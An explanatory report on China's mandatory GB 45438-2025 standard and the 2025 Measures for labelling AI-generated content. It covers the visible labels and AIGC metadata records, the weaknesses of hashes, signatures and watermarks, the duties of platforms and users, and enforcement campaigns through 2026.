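# China's GB 45438-2025 Standard for Labelling AI-Generated Content

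## The standard, the Measures and the labels that users see or hear

GB 45438-2025 is China's mandatory national standard for labelling AI-generated text, images, audio, video and virtual scenes. The English title on its cover is *Cybersecurity technology—Labeling method for content generated by artificial intelligence* (Standardization Administration of China, 2025). It has applied since 1 September 2025. A company that offers the Chinese public an image generator, for example, has to put words such as "AI生成" ("AI generated") at an edge or corner of the picture, in lettering of a minimum size. It also has to write a short record into the file's metadata, the descriptive data inside the file, which software on other services can read.

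The standard accompanies the Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content (the Measures), which the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, issued in March 2025 with the industry and public security ministries and the broadcasting administration. The Measures specify who must label content, when they must do so, and what platforms must check, while the standard specifies the labels' wording, position, size and data format. CAC described this division in an official question-and-answer text, which *China's new rule requiring tech companies to label AI-generated content*, from the Chinese technology regulation newsletter Geopolitechs, reproduces in Chinese and English. Article 11 of the Measures links the two documents by requiring service providers to comply with mandatory national standards as well. Commentators often confuse the two. Geopolitechs, for example,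 attributes the platforms' checking duties to "Article 6 of the Labeling Standard", but those duties are in Article 6 of the Measures, and none of the standard's clauses covers checking.

### Legal status and origins

The standard's cover gives its date of issue as 28 February 2025, slightly earlier than the Measures, which are dated 7 March. CAC put the Measures on its website on 14 March (Cyberspace Administration of China, *Methods for Identifying Synthetic Content Generated by Artificial Intelligence* (2025), as the title reads in a translated print of the page). Both took effect on 1 September 2025, and CGTN's *China enforces new rules on labeling AI-generated content* (2025) reported the start that day. CAC said it left about six months because companies needed time to study the rules and build the functions.

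"GB" abbreviates *guobiao*, "national standard". Geopolitechs' *China's mandatory national standards on AI generated content labeling* explains that a plain GB number marks a mandatory standard and GB/T a recommended one. One recommended standard is GB/T 45654-2025, on basic safety requirements for generative AI services, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated in *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025). According to *Labelling AI-Generated Content in China* (2026), from the Oxford China Policy Lab (OCPL), GB 45438-2025 is the first mandatory national standard on AI. Geopolitechs puts the authority of mandatory standards close to that of laws and regulations, and thinks compliance staff may find them more useful in practice than laws and regulations. In the Chinese text of the Q&A, CAC classes the Measures as a normative document (规范性文件), which ranks below a departmental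 rule, and presents them as a refinement of duties already in force. The Measures contain no fines of their own, and Article 13 leaves violations to the competent authorities under existing law.

According to its cover, the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China issued the standard. According to the foreword, the Office of the Central Cyberspace Affairs Commission, the Communist Party body that operates in public as CAC, proposed the standard and is in charge of it. SESEC (2025), a European project that follows Chinese standards work, gives the same account. But English accounts often credit the wrong body. MLex's *China sets mandatory national standard for AI content labeling method* (2025) reported that TC260, the national technical committee for cybersecurity standards, had issued the standard. The law firm Loeb & Loeb's *China's AI-Labeling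 Measures and Mandatory National Standards Take Effect September 1* (2025) credited TC260 and the market regulator with finalising it.

TC260, a technical committee of the Standardization Administration, has a narrower documented role than issuing the standard. It ran the public consultation on the draft from 14 September to 13 November 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened Consultation on Mandatory National Standard Labeling method*. It also publishes non-binding practice guides on how to carry out the standard. Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Image Content* describes one from August 2025 on image files. TC260 may well have drafted the standard, but the foreword lists no drafters. China also notified the draft to the World Trade Organization, which gave foreign governments a chance to comment. The Bureau of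 Philippine Standards' *Notice to Relevant Stakeholders* (2024) gives 17 October 2024 as the date of distribution and 16 December as the deadline for comments.

The duty to label predates both documents, though the 2025 standard added binding numerical requirements. In November 2019 CAC and two other agencies issued rules on online audio and video, *网络音视频信息服务管理规定* (2019). Reuters' *China announces new rules for online video and audio content* (2019) reported that any use of AI or virtual reality needed a prominent mark under these rules. They did not define "prominent" in technical terms, OCPL notes. From March 2022, rules on recommendation algorithms required services that found unlabelled synthetic content to label it before passing it on. The Deep Synthesis Provisions, CAC's *互联网信息服务深度合成管理规定* (2022), took effect on 10 January 2023. They extended the duty to text, images and virtual scenes,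 and introduced the two-part design that is still in use. Under Article 16, providers must use technical means to add a label that does not interfere with use. Under Article 17, they must add a prominent label where the public might be confused. The 2023 rules on generative AI services referred back to these Provisions, and TC260 published a guide on labelling that August, according to Inside Privacy's *Labeling of AI-Generated Content* (2023).

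### Two kinds of label and two kinds of company

An explicit label is text, sound or graphics that users can clearly see or hear, either in the content or in the interface around it. It is mainly meant to alert the public. An implicit label is stored in the file's data, where users do not readily notice it, and records information about the content. The standard requires one implicit label, a metadata entry called the AIGC field. It also permits, but does not require, hidden watermarks in the content.

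A generation provider is any organisation or individual that uses AI to offer the public a service that generates or synthesises content. The standard expressly includes services offered through a programming interface, so a developer who sells access to a model can be a generation provider without running an app. A firm that runs a model only for its own staff does not fit the definition, because it is not serving the public. The standard defines a distribution platform, almost circularly, as an online information service provider that provides services for spreading online content, which in practice means social networks, video sites and the like. One company can be both, as with ByteDance, which runs the image and video generator Dreamina and the video platform Douyin.

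### The rules for each medium

Almost every explicit label needs two elements. One is "人工智能" ("artificial intelligence") or the letters "AI". The other is "生成" ("generated") or "合成" ("synthesised"), or both words together. "AI生成" is enough, though the examples in the annexes also use the longer "人工智能生成合成". Geopolitechs' English translation renders 应 as "should" throughout these clauses, but in Chinese standards 应 marks a requirement.

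| Medium (clause) | Form of the label | Position | Size, duration or legibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text (5.1) | Words, or a corner mark with "AI" | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Clear font and colour |
| Images (5.2) | Words | Edge or corner | Text height at least 5% of the shortest side; clear font |
| Audio (5.3) | Spoken notice, or the Morse rhythm for "AI" | Start, end or a suitable point in the middle | Normal speaking speed; clear rhythm |
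| Video (5.4) | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame; middle and end optional | Text height at least 5% of the shortest side; at least 2 seconds; clear font |
| Virtual scenes (5.5) | Words | Edge or corner of the opening frame; later points optional | Text height at least 5% of the shortest side; clear font |
| Interfaces (5.6) | Words | Near the content, or at the top, bottom or background of the screen | Continuous display; clear font and colour |

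The rule is easiest for text, where a provider can use a corner mark (角标), a small sign beside the text, with just the letters "AI" and not the word "generated". Loeb & Loeb call this a superscript. Geopolitechs' English version of the CAC Q&A translates the term as "watermarks", which could easily lead a reader to think the standard requires a watermark. Images and video have no such short form. A bare "AI" badge in the corner of a picture does not meet clause 5.2, and neither does an icon without words.

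The lettering in an image label must be at least 5% as high as the image's shortest side is long. An image of 1920 by 1080 pixels therefore needs lettering at least 54 pixels high, whether it is landscape or portrait. A square image with sides of 1024 pixels needs at least 51.2 pixels, which rounds up to 52. For a round or irregular image, the provider measures the shortest side of the rectangle that encloses it.

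These labels are fairly large. Chinese characters are about as wide as they are tall, so the eight characters of "人工智能生成合成" at 54 pixels take up some 430 pixels, more than a fifth of the width of the 1920-pixel image. "AI生成" takes well under half of that, which gives providers a reason to prefer it. The 2023 draft of TC260's guide set a lower minimum of 0.3% of the screen or text 20 pixels high, according to the law firm Akin's *Technical Committee Issues Practical Guide to Cybersecurity Standards*. Twenty pixels is less than 2% of a 1080-pixel side, and that share shrinks as images get bigger. The new clause sets only the height of the label, although OCPL describes it as a rule about width.

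Clause 5.2 requires text labels to have a clear font and a clear colour, but image, video and virtual-scene labels need only a clear font. A provider could try pale grey letters on a white sky, but that would be hard to defend under Article 4 of the Measures, which requires the label on an image to be conspicuous.

The same 5% rule applies to video, and the label must appear in the opening frame and stay on screen for at least two seconds at normal playback speed. A ten-minute video can therefore satisfy clause 5.4 with a two-second label at the start, which anyone can remove by trimming the opening. Article 4 of the Measures partly makes up for this by requiring conspicuous labels both on the opening frame and around the player. Geopolitechs' English translation has "or" between the two places, but the Chinese text uses 和 ("and"). The label around the player helps only while people watch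 the video on that page. Virtual scenes follow the video rule without the two-second minimum.

An audio label can be either a spoken notice or a rhythm. The spoken notice must contain both elements and be read at normal speaking speed, which a note in the standard puts at about 120 to 160 Chinese characters a minute. At that speed, the six characters of "人工智能生成" take between 2.25 and 3 seconds. The rhythm is short, long, short, short, which spells "AI" in Morse code ("A" is short-long and "I" is short-short). CAC presented it as one of several low-cost methods, but listeners who know neither Morse code nor the rule may not realise that it identifies AI-generated content.

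A label at the start of a recording comes before the AI-generated sound, and a label at the end comes after it. For voice assistants, automated customer service and navigation, the start and end are those of one "round" of interaction, which the standard does not define. If each instruction from a navigation app counts as a round, the driver would hear a notice with each one. Article 4 of the Measures lets audio providers avoid this by putting a conspicuous notice in the interface instead.

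Clause 5.6 governs interface notices, which most people will know from chat apps. The words must stay on display, either near the content or somewhere suitable on the screen, but there is no minimum size. The People's Daily article *China advances end-to-end governance of AI-generated content* (Jin, 2025) describes a user who noticed a new line in an AI app: "This AI-generated response serves for reference only." That wording has both elements. Under Article 4, an interface notice can replace a label inside the content for text and audio but not for images, so a picture produced by a chatbot needs its own lettering even if the screen shows a notice.

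When a provider offers functions to download, copy or export content, Article 4 requires it to ensure that the files contain a compliant explicit label. If a chatbot relies on an on-screen notice, its provider must therefore add a label when a user saves an answer as a document. The rule is less clear for copied text, because the article covers copying but refers to labels in "files", and a paragraph on a clipboard is not obviously a file.

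### When an explicit label is compulsory

Not all AI output needs an explicit label. Article 4 of the Measures applies to services covered by the first paragraph of Article 17 of the Deep Synthesis Provisions, which lists types of service and covers them only where they "may cause the public to be confused or mistaken" (可能导致公众混淆或者误认). This condition does not apply to the implicit label. Summaries regularly leave it out. SESEC wrote that providers must generally display visible marks on "any AI-generated content", and Loeb & Loeb state the duty without qualification. CAC did much the same in one answer of its Q&A and mentioned the condition only two answers later.

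Annex B of the standard lists typical services where an explicit label is called for if the public might be confused:

- chatbots, writing tools and other services that imitate a person to generate or edit text;
- synthetic or imitated voices, and edits that significantly change a person's identifying features;
- face generation and face swapping in images or video;
- manipulation of faces or posture in images or video;
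- immersive, realistic virtual scenes;
- text-to-image and other image generation;
- music and other audio generation;
- text-to-video and image-to-video generation;
- other services that generate or significantly change information content.

The list in the 2022 Provisions had five entries. Annex B splits the entry on faces in two and adds image, music and video generators by name. The annex is informative, so it illustrates the rule but is not binding. That makes little difference, because the last entry, also in the 2022 Provisions, is broad enough to cover nearly any generative service.

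So the list excludes very little, and the condition depends on the word "confused". Neither the Measures nor the standard defines it, and OCPL also finds it unclear. On the plain wording, a service has to be on the list and also be capable of confusing people. There is still not much room for interpretation for the mainstream generators. The test is whether the public *may* be confused, so a provider cannot wait for proof that someone was. The public also includes people who see the text or picture later, somewhere else, so a provider would have a weak argument if it said that nobody who opens an app with "AI" in its name mistakes the answers for a human's. Chatbots are also the first entry on both lists.

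The rules leave far more room for interpretation with editing tools. The 2022 Provisions count image enhancement and image repair as deep synthesis, so they cover software that sharpens an old photograph. A sharper photograph probably doesn't confuse the public if the faces stay the same. Replacing the sky is harder to judge, and adding a person to the scene would presumably confuse the public. The texts give no threshold for any of these edits. According to SESEC's *China's Action in Regulating AI-Generated Content*, European companies asked during the 2024 consultation how to label content that is partly AI-generated and partly original. The final standard still defines AI-generated content as information generated or synthesised with AI, and sets no minimum for how much of it AI must have made.

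A provider that decides its service is outside Article 17's first paragraph still has a lighter duty under the second. It must offer users a prominent labelling function and tell them that they can use it. The provider makes the initial judgement, but the regulator can later disagree. Because a label is easy to add and a misjudgement could lead CAC to intervene, a cautious company will probably label borderline output anyway, unless its customers object to the label. Under a separate exemption in Article 9 of the Measures, users can ask for output without an explicit label.

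## The record written into the file's metadata

OCPL points out that a picture provided without a visible label under Article 9 still needs its implicit label. The metadata then holds the only label the provider has to add. Phones use the same part of a file to record each photo's date and camera model. People do not see this data when they open the picture, and software can add, change or delete it without changing the pixels, so the label is easy to add and easy for other software to read, but also easy to lose.

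### The seven values

Clause 6.1 of the standard requires the implicit label to contain five things: whether the content is AI-generated, the name or code of the generation provider, the provider's own number for the item, the name or code of the distribution platform, and the platform's number for the item. Annex E, which is binding, puts these in a text string and adds a reserved field for each of the two companies, making seven values. The string is in JSON, a common format that pairs each name with a value in quotation marks. The name of the metadata field must contain "AIGC", short for AI-generated content.

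In the table's hypothetical example, a user makes a picture of a flooded street with company A's image generator and then posts it on platform B.

| Name in the record | What it holds | When A generates the picture | After B publishes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 1: is AI-generated; 2: may be; 3: is suspected to be | 1 | 1 |
| ContentProducer | Generation provider's name or code | A's code | A's code |
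| ProduceID | Provider's unique number for the item | A-1001 | A-1001 |
| ReservedCode1 | Optional security data from the provider | A's data, or empty | Unchanged |
| ContentPropagator | Distribution platform's name or code | A's code | B's code |
| PropagateID | Platform's unique number for the item | A-1001 | B-52 |
| ReservedCode2 | Optional security data from the platform | Empty | B's data, or empty |

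Company A knows that its own generator made the picture, so it writes 1. The values 2 and 3 are for platforms that have only a user's declaration or their own detection results. Company A initially enters its own details in the two propagator values as well, following a note for generation providers in Annex E. If the company and number are the same in both places, software can infer that no platform has yet added its details.

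The record has no timestamp. *AI Identity* (2026), a survey of identity standards for AI agents, lists a generation timestamp among the standard's metadata fields, but neither clause 6 nor Annex E includes one. The mistake may come from older guidance. The format in TC260's 2023 guide, which Inside Privacy reproduced, consisted of the service provider, the time and a content ID. The 2025 standard dropped the time and added the platform's details. The record also has no field for the AI model's name, the prompt or a list of later edits.

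### Permitted characters and provider codes

Annex E requires companies to build the values mainly from 92 single-byte characters, which are the unaccented letters, digits and most of the punctuation on an English keyboard. The range excludes the space. It also excludes the double quotation mark and the backslash because both have a special function in JSON, though a quotation mark may appear after a backslash.

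Chinese characters take up more than one byte in GB 18030, the Chinese encoding that the standard refers to, so they fall outside the range. Because the standard says "mainly" (主要), it does not ban a company name in Chinese outright. But a provider that used one would risk having it turned into gibberish by software that assumed the wrong encoding, because GB 18030 and UTF-8, the usual encoding on the web, store Chinese characters differently. Both store the 92 characters identically, so a name in Latin letters avoids that problem, but two companies can easily have the same one.

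Using a code instead of a name solves both problems. TC260 adopted coding rules for generation providers and distribution platforms on 14 March 2025, the day CAC published the Measures, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Information Security Standardisation Technical Committee adopted guidelines on coding rules*. The rules are a practice guide, and Annex E accepts either a name or a code.

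Alibaba Cloud's *Add identifiers to AIGC videos*, a help page for developers, explains the code character by character. The sample record on the page, once decoded, contains the code 001191330106MA2CFLDG4R10001. It has 27 characters:

- "00" is the version of the coding rules;
- "1" means that the provider is an organisation (an individual would have "2");
- "1" means that a unified social credit code, the registration number of a Chinese organisation, comes next;
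- "91330106MA2CFLDG4R" is that registration number;
- "1" marks a generation service ("2" would mark distribution);
- "0001" is the company's own number for the service or model.

Anyone with the code can look up the company in the public register. A company with several generators can use the last four digits to tell them apart.

### When a second platform publishes the picture

Article 6 of the Measures requires a platform that identifies content as AI-generated, possibly AI-generated or apparently AI-generated to add its own name or code and content number to the metadata. In the example, platform B replaces A's details in the two propagator values with its own. If someone then downloads the picture from B and posts it on platform C, C has the same duty, but clause 6.1 allows only one such record in a file, and that record can hold only one platform's details.

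The standard does not specify what C should do. Digital Policy Alert lists the same seven fields from TC260's guide on image files, with no extra field for an earlier platform. C will most likely overwrite B's name and number, since it could not otherwise add its own. The record would then show that A made the picture and C published it, but would no longer name B. After ten platforms, it would still name only A and the latest one. Without a timestamp, it also would not show when any of this happened.

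An investigator could still try to trace the picture back. C may know which account uploaded it and may have kept a copy of the record as it arrived, but the standard does not require C to keep that copy.

AI editing causes a similar problem with the ContentProducer field. If company D's tool adds a boat to A's picture of a flooded street, both companies have generated part of the picture, but the record has only one ContentProducer value. The standard does not specify which company's code to enter. Annex E also gives no instructions for a platform that receives a file with no record and suspects that AI made it, but does not know whose generator was used.

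### Where the record sits in a file

Annex E specifies the field's name and contents but not its position in each type of file. TC260 specified the positions on 28 August 2025, four days before the standard took effect. MLex's *China's issues guidelines on labeling, detecting AI-generated content* (2025) lists six practice guides from that week: one each for text, image, audio and video files, one on metadata security and one on detection. Companies had seen drafts of the guides in June.

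For images, the guide uses XMP, a widely used system for storing metadata, and gives TC260 its own namespace, a prefix that keeps its entries separate from other people's. According to Digital Policy Alert, the record goes into the APP1 segment of a JPEG, an iTXt text chunk in a PNG, or an application extension in a GIF, which is a block for data that particular programs use. The guide also allows alternatives, such as another kind of PNG text chunk or the user-comment field of EXIF, the format in which cameras store their settings. A platform that checks only the XMP data could therefore miss a record that follows the guide.

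Text is harder to label this way because text that a user copies from a chatbot into a social media post carries no metadata. The June draft of the text guide covered Word's file format, PDF, Markdown and the Chinese document formats UOF and OFD, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 opened consultation on Guidelines on Identification Methods for AI-Generated Synthetic Text*.

Small differences in implementation can also stop software from finding a value. The table on Alibaba Cloud's English help page has "ReserveCode1" and "PropatorID" where the standard has "ReservedCode1" and "PropagateID", although the code samples on the same page use the correct names. If a developer copied the names from the table, other companies' software might be able to read only part of the resulting record.

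Some software already reads the field. Alibaba Cloud's *Best practices for detecting and labeling AIGC* describes services that look for an implicit label in an image or video and return its contents. According to the page, the company's text and voice services only estimate whether AI made the content.

### Hashes, signatures and forged records

Anyone with a metadata editor can change a provider's code to a competitor's, or add a record to a genuine photograph to make it look AI-generated. The standard's two reserved fields can hold security data to guard against this, but the protection is weak because Annex E makes this optional, so a provider can leave both fields empty and still comply.

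How much protection a reserved field gives depends on what the company puts in it. A hash is a short, fixed-length string computed from data with a public formula, and it changes if the data changes at all. This makes it good for finding accidental damage. But because the formula involves no secret, a forger who replaces A's code can also replace the hash with a new one that matches the altered record.

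A digital signature requires a private key, which only the signer has. TransparentMeta's *Cryptographic signature*, from the documentation of a tool for labelling audio files, explains that anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the data and whether it has changed since. Signing software normally computes a hash of the data and then signs the hash with the private key, so a forger without the key can compute the hash but can't sign it.

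The standard's own example blurs this difference. Annex F.4 describes a provider that uses a hash algorithm to put a digital signature on the metadata, and shows the result as a string of 40 hexadecimal digits, or 160 bits. A hash from SHA-1, an old and now weak algorithm, has exactly this length. A signature made with SM2, the Chinese national signature algorithm, takes 128 hexadecimal digits, and one made with a 2048-bit RSA key takes 512, so the example is probably a hash. It could be a keyed hash, which stops forgers by mixing a secret into the calculation, but then only companies that have the secret can check it. Annex F is only informative, but a developer who copied the example with a plain hash would get very little protection.

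Alibaba Cloud similarly suggests a hash based on the ContentProducer and ProduceID values. Both values are readable in the record, so anyone can recompute the hash unless it uses a key. The sample value in Alibaba Cloud's table, d41d8cd98f00b204e9800998ecf8427e, is the MD5 hash of empty input and is presumably a placeholder.

The August guide on metadata security adds provisions for digital signatures and defines a JSON structure called "SecurityData", according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Guidelines on Cybersecurity Protection for AI-Generated Synthetic Content Identification Metadata*. This structure must include the type and version of the data. Other parts are optional, including separate entries for data that the public can verify and data that it cannot. The guide also uses standard identifiers for the algorithms, so that a platform can tell which one it needs for verification.

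The guide also deals with copied records. If A signs only the metadata, someone can paste the whole record, signature included, into a different picture, and the signature will still be valid because nobody has changed what A signed. A can prevent this by signing a hash of the image data along with the metadata. But an ordinary hash no longer matches once a platform compresses the picture, even if it looks the same. The guide therefore provides for content fingerprints, which programs calculate from how something looks or sounds and which can tolerate small changes. Its annexes recommend which parts of a JPEG or PNG file to include in the calculation.

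Provider A should sign only the values that platform B will leave unchanged. If A signs all seven, B will invalidate the signature when it adds its own name, as the law requires. B can put its own signature in ReservedCode2. If platform C later overwrites B's details, it will presumably replace B's signature too.

All of this is voluntary. A signature does not stop anyone from deleting the record, and a platform that receives a file without a record cannot tell whether someone removed it or it never existed. C2PA also relies on signatures, but its signed manifests can keep a longer history of a file.

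### Companies and items, but not users

The record identifies the company that generated the picture, the platform that published it, and the number each assigned to it. It has no entry for the person who typed the prompt or the person who posted the result. IPTC, which maintains metadata standards for the news industry, notes in *China and Spain introduce AI generated content labelling requirements* that no globally recognised numbering system exists for individual pieces of content. Two providers could both use the number 1001, so a reader also needs the company's code to tell which picture the number refers to.

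The companies' own records can link the file to a person. Police who find the picture of the flooded street can read A's code and the number A-1001 and ask A which account generated it. They can also ask B who uploaded item B-52. Article 16 of the 2022 Deep Synthesis Provisions requires providers to keep logs, and Article 9 requires them to verify users' real identities before letting them publish. When a user asks for output without a visible label, the Measures require the provider to keep logs, including information about the recipient, for at least six months.

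The standard does not require a provider to store the item number together with the user's account, but a provider that has to give every item a unique number would probably do so anyway. A provider could also build an account number into ProduceID, because the standard requires only that this number be unique. A careful provider would use a random string, from which outsiders can learn nothing. The item number in Alibaba Cloud's sample record looks like a random string.

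### Lost metadata and content watermarks

A screenshot doesn't contain the record, because the phone or computer makes a new file from what is on the screen and the AIGC field isn't displayed there. OCPL also lists format conversion, export from editing software and uploading to another platform as ways to lose the metadata. None of these requires technical skill or a wish to deceive. A user who converts a PNG to a JPEG to make it smaller may delete the label without knowing it existed.

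In a September 2026 experiment, described in *Drowning in AI Slop*, Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026) made 17 images and videos with ten AI tools and uploaded them to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. Files from two of the tools, Kling and HappyHorse, contained the AIGC field with the Label value 1. When the researchers downloaded posts, they found that the platforms had removed most of the original signals about the files' origin. The main exceptions were signals that OpenAI's and Google's own verification tools could detect, which in Google's case means SynthID, a watermark in the content itself. The experiment shows that the Chinese label can disappear in ordinary use once a file leaves the Chinese system. The result may not hold for Douyin or WeChat, because the Chinese rules do not bind the four tested services as they operate in Europe.

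A content watermark is a hidden signal in the pixels, sound or words, so it can survive a screenshot that removes the metadata. Article 5 of the Measures published by the Cyberspace Administration of China encourages providers to add one. Clause 6.2 of the standard permits watermarks in a single sentence and prescribes no format, content or minimum strength. *AI Identity* is wrong here too when it says the standard specifies "watermark formats". Alibaba Cloud's description of the required identifiers as "metadata tags or digital watermarks" could also mislead, because a provider that used only a watermark would not comply.

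Cost seems to be the main reason for leaving watermarks optional. Geopolitechs' *CAC Tech Bureau Head on China's AI-Generated Content Labeling Rules* reports that Yu, a CAC official, said the design reflects what most platforms can do and afford. Yu presented the mix of visible labels and metadata as an alternative to relying only on complex watermarking. This argument is reasonable for small companies, which can add metadata with a few lines of code, but less convincing for the largest ones, some of which already sell watermarking as a service.

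Watermarks usually hold very little data. Alibaba Cloud's video watermark holds 32, 40 or 64 bits, while a 27-character provider code takes up 216 bits in ordinary text encoding. The watermark therefore cannot hold the provider code as plain text, let alone the whole AIGC record, but it could hold a short number that the provider looks up in its own database. OCPL notes that strong compression can also damage a watermark, as can attacks in which an AI model redraws the picture. Developers can test for some of this damage with Li, He and colleagues' *UniMark* (2025), an open-source toolkit from Shanghai AI Laboratory that checks image watermarks against 25 kinds of distortion. The toolkit offers visible labels and hidden watermarks but does not yet write the compulsory metadata, which is left for future work.

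The lack of a common format matters most when a picture moves between companies. The 2023 guide said providers should have an interface or tool for extracting their watermarks, but the 2025 standard has no such clause. If someone uploads a screenshot of A's picture of the flooded street to platform B, B can read A's watermark only if A added one and gave B a way to detect it. Otherwise, B has to rely on what the user declares, its own detection software, and the visible lettering if nobody has cropped it out.

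## What platforms, app stores and users must do, and how far they comply

Article 6 of the Measures sets the order in which a platform checks whether an uploaded picture is AI-generated. The platform first looks for the AIGC field in the metadata. If there is no record, it relies on what the user declares, and if the user declares nothing, on any signs of AI that it detects. The wording of the public notice is less certain at each step.

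| What the platform has | Notice near the content | Label value |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata that clearly marks the file as AI-generated | The content is AI-generated | 1 |
| No record, but the user declares AI | The content may be AI-generated | 2 |
| No record or declaration, but the platform detects a visible label or other traces of AI | The content is suspected to be AI-generated | 3 |

In all three cases, B must also add the Label value and its own details to the metadata. If B has none of these clues, it can publish the picture without a notice.

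This order has some odd results. Even when the user who made a picture declares that AI generated it, B tells the public only that it "may be" AI-generated, presumably because B cannot check the declaration. A visible label counts for even less. If a screenshot still has "AI生成" in the corner but the uploader declares nothing, Article 6 prescribes only the "suspected" notice. The rules also leave a gap for files that arrive from another platform with a Label value of 2 or 3. The first row does not fit because their record does not clearly mark them as AI-generated, and the second and third do not fit because they have a record. The next platform will probably repeat the previous one's weaker notice.

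Article 6 requires platforms to check whether a file's metadata contains an AI-generation label, but not whether the label is genuine. A platform could therefore put the strongest of the three notices on a real photograph that carries a forged label. The Measures contain no procedure for the photographer to object, so any appeal depends on the platform's own complaints system.

### App stores and unlabelled output on request

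Under Article 7, an app store that reviews a new app must ask the developer whether the app offers AI generation. If it does, the store must check the developer's labelling materials. The article does not require the store to generate a picture and inspect the file, so an app with good paperwork and faulty labels could pass. Some stores now do more. In July 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) reported that Huawei had added a special review of AI registration and labelling to its store. *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026), a CAC statement reprinted by Xinhua, reports that by September Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO and vivo were also retesting samples of apps already in their stores.

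Article 8 requires service providers to explain their labelling methods and styles in the user agreement and to prompt users to read them. Article 9 lets users ask for output without an explicit label. The provider may agree, but only if the user agreement first makes clear that the user is responsible for labelling the content and for how it is used.

The Cyberspace Administration of China explained in its Q&A that users who receive content without an explicit label must declare it and add the label before publishing it. Article 9 therefore shifts labelling from the provider to the user, who has less reason to do it. The provider only has to keep its logs for six months, so unless another rule applies, it may have deleted them before the content causes trouble.

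Article 9 does not limit the purpose of the request or stop the provider from charging for it. OCPL found three approaches at ByteDance alone. Dramart, a service for making short AI videos, directs users to a watermark-free option and explains the legal requirements. Dreamina puts a visible watermark on free users' output but not on paying subscribers' output. Seedance 2.0, a service for overseas users, omits the watermark by default, though people in China can still obtain its output. OCPL says the extent to which providers profit from Article 9 is speculative. It is also unclear whether buying a subscription counts as a request under the article, but the wording does not obviously rule this out if the agreement explains the user's duties and the provider keeps its logs.

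### Users and the ban on tampering

Article 10 requires people who publish AI-generated content to declare it and to use the platform's labelling function. Unlike the provider's duty to add an explicit label, this duty applies whether or not the content could confuse the public. Its literal wording covers even a birthday greeting written by a chatbot. CAC is unlikely to act on such a minor case, but a user who posts something more serious cannot argue that nobody would have been misled.

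The same article bans everyone from maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels, and from supplying tools or services for doing so. It also bans harming other people's rights through improper labelling, which would presumably cover a seller who marks a competitor's real product photo as AI-generated. The Measures do not define "maliciously" (恶意). The word probably excludes a user who loses the metadata by converting a file, but it is less clear whether it excludes an illustrator who crops out the visible label because it spoils the picture.

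Courts can also take a missing label into account. China Daily's *Court holds users liable for generated content online* (2026) describes a March 2026 Beijing judgment against a user whose AI videos spread false stories about a dead livestreamer, including one that pills and drink had kept the person working. The streamer's agency sued over harm to its own reputation, and the court ordered an apology and compensation. It found that the user had broken existing rules by failing to label the videos or cite sources. But the videos were also false and defamatory, so the case doesn't show that a missing label alone would lead to damages.

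### Filing duties and penalties

Article 12 requires providers to include labelling materials when they file their algorithms or go through safety assessments. OCPL notes that public AI services have to file with CAC before they launch, which lets the regulator see the labels early. The article also requires providers to share labelling information to help prevent and fight crime. AGORA's *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content* (2025), an English version in a database of AI laws, mistranslates this clause. It has providers combating "the provision of support and assistance" for crime, whereas in the Chinese text they provide support and assistance to those who fight crime.

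Because Article 13 leaves penalties to other laws, the penalty for a missing label depends on which law the regulator applies. It could apply the Cybersecurity Law, whose first revision took effect on 1 January 2026. The revision increased penalties, according to the law firm Bird & Bird's *China Data Protection and Cybersecurity*. It also added a general clause on AI, according to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in China*. The clause commits the government to improving ethical norms and strengthening risk monitoring and safety oversight, but does not specify the penalty for a missing label. Xinhua's *China's AI content-labelling rules tame risks* quoted experts who were still asking for clearer penalties in February 2026.

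### Enforcement up to late 2026

CAC enforces the rules partly through campaigns lasting a few months, in which its local offices and the platforms look for particular problems and then publish totals. MLex's *Chinese Internet regulator cracks down on AI-technology misuse in new initiative* (2025) reported the results of a campaign that ended before the Measures took effect. TechNode (2026) reported the February 2026 figures. The other figures in the table come from CAC's announcements.

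| Results published | Accounts acted on | Content removed | What the action covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Nearly 3,700 | Over 960,000 items | Face and voice swapping, poor labelling and other misuse of AI |
| February 2026 | 13,421 | Over 543,000 items | Unlabelled AI content, including fabricated stories and impersonation |
| 6 July 2026 | Over 26,000 | Over 6 million items | Unregistered models, weak filters, data poisoning and poor labelling |
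| 10 July 2026 | Over 21,000 | Over 241,000 videos | Missing or wrong tags on short videos, including staged scenes |
| 2 September 2026 | Over 49,000 | Over 5.61 million items | False, violent or vulgar AI content, impersonation and harm to minors |

The February action comes closest to a count of labelling violations. Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration published batch of typical cases regarding investigations into online platforms* (2026) dates it to 12 February. Li (2026), in *China cracks down on unlabeled AI content on Weibo, Douyin*, calls it the first major enforcement action disclosed since labelling became compulsory. But many of the accounts had also impersonated public figures or made up incidents, and CAC could have acted against some of them without any labelling rule.

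The social network Rednote responded almost at once. TMTPost's *RedNote to Restrict Distribution of Unmarked AI-Generated Content* (2026) reported on 13 February that the company had announced it would detect undeclared AI content, tag it and restrict its distribution. The Measures require platforms to tag such content but not to restrict its distribution.

On 28 April, CAC announced action over three ByteDance products: the video editor Jianying (the Chinese version of CapCut), the character-chat app Maoxiang (Catbox) and the generator Jimeng AI (Dreamina). According to *China regulator flags AI labeling failures at ByteDance apps* (Jiang, 2026), CAC found that they had failed to label AI content effectively, citing the Cybersecurity Law and the rules on generative AI and labelling. Local regulators summoned the operators, ordered corrections, issued warnings and penalised the staff responsible.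 Jiang mentions no fine and does not describe which labels were missing, so it is unclear whether the case involved Dreamina's paid watermark-free tier. The case shows that CAC will act against one of the country's largest AI companies as well as small accounts.

OECD's *China Removes 98,000 Accounts for Unlabeled AI-Generated Content* (2026), an entry in an AI incident database, gave a much larger number soon afterwards. Software wrote the entry's summary, so the figure needs confirmation from CAC.

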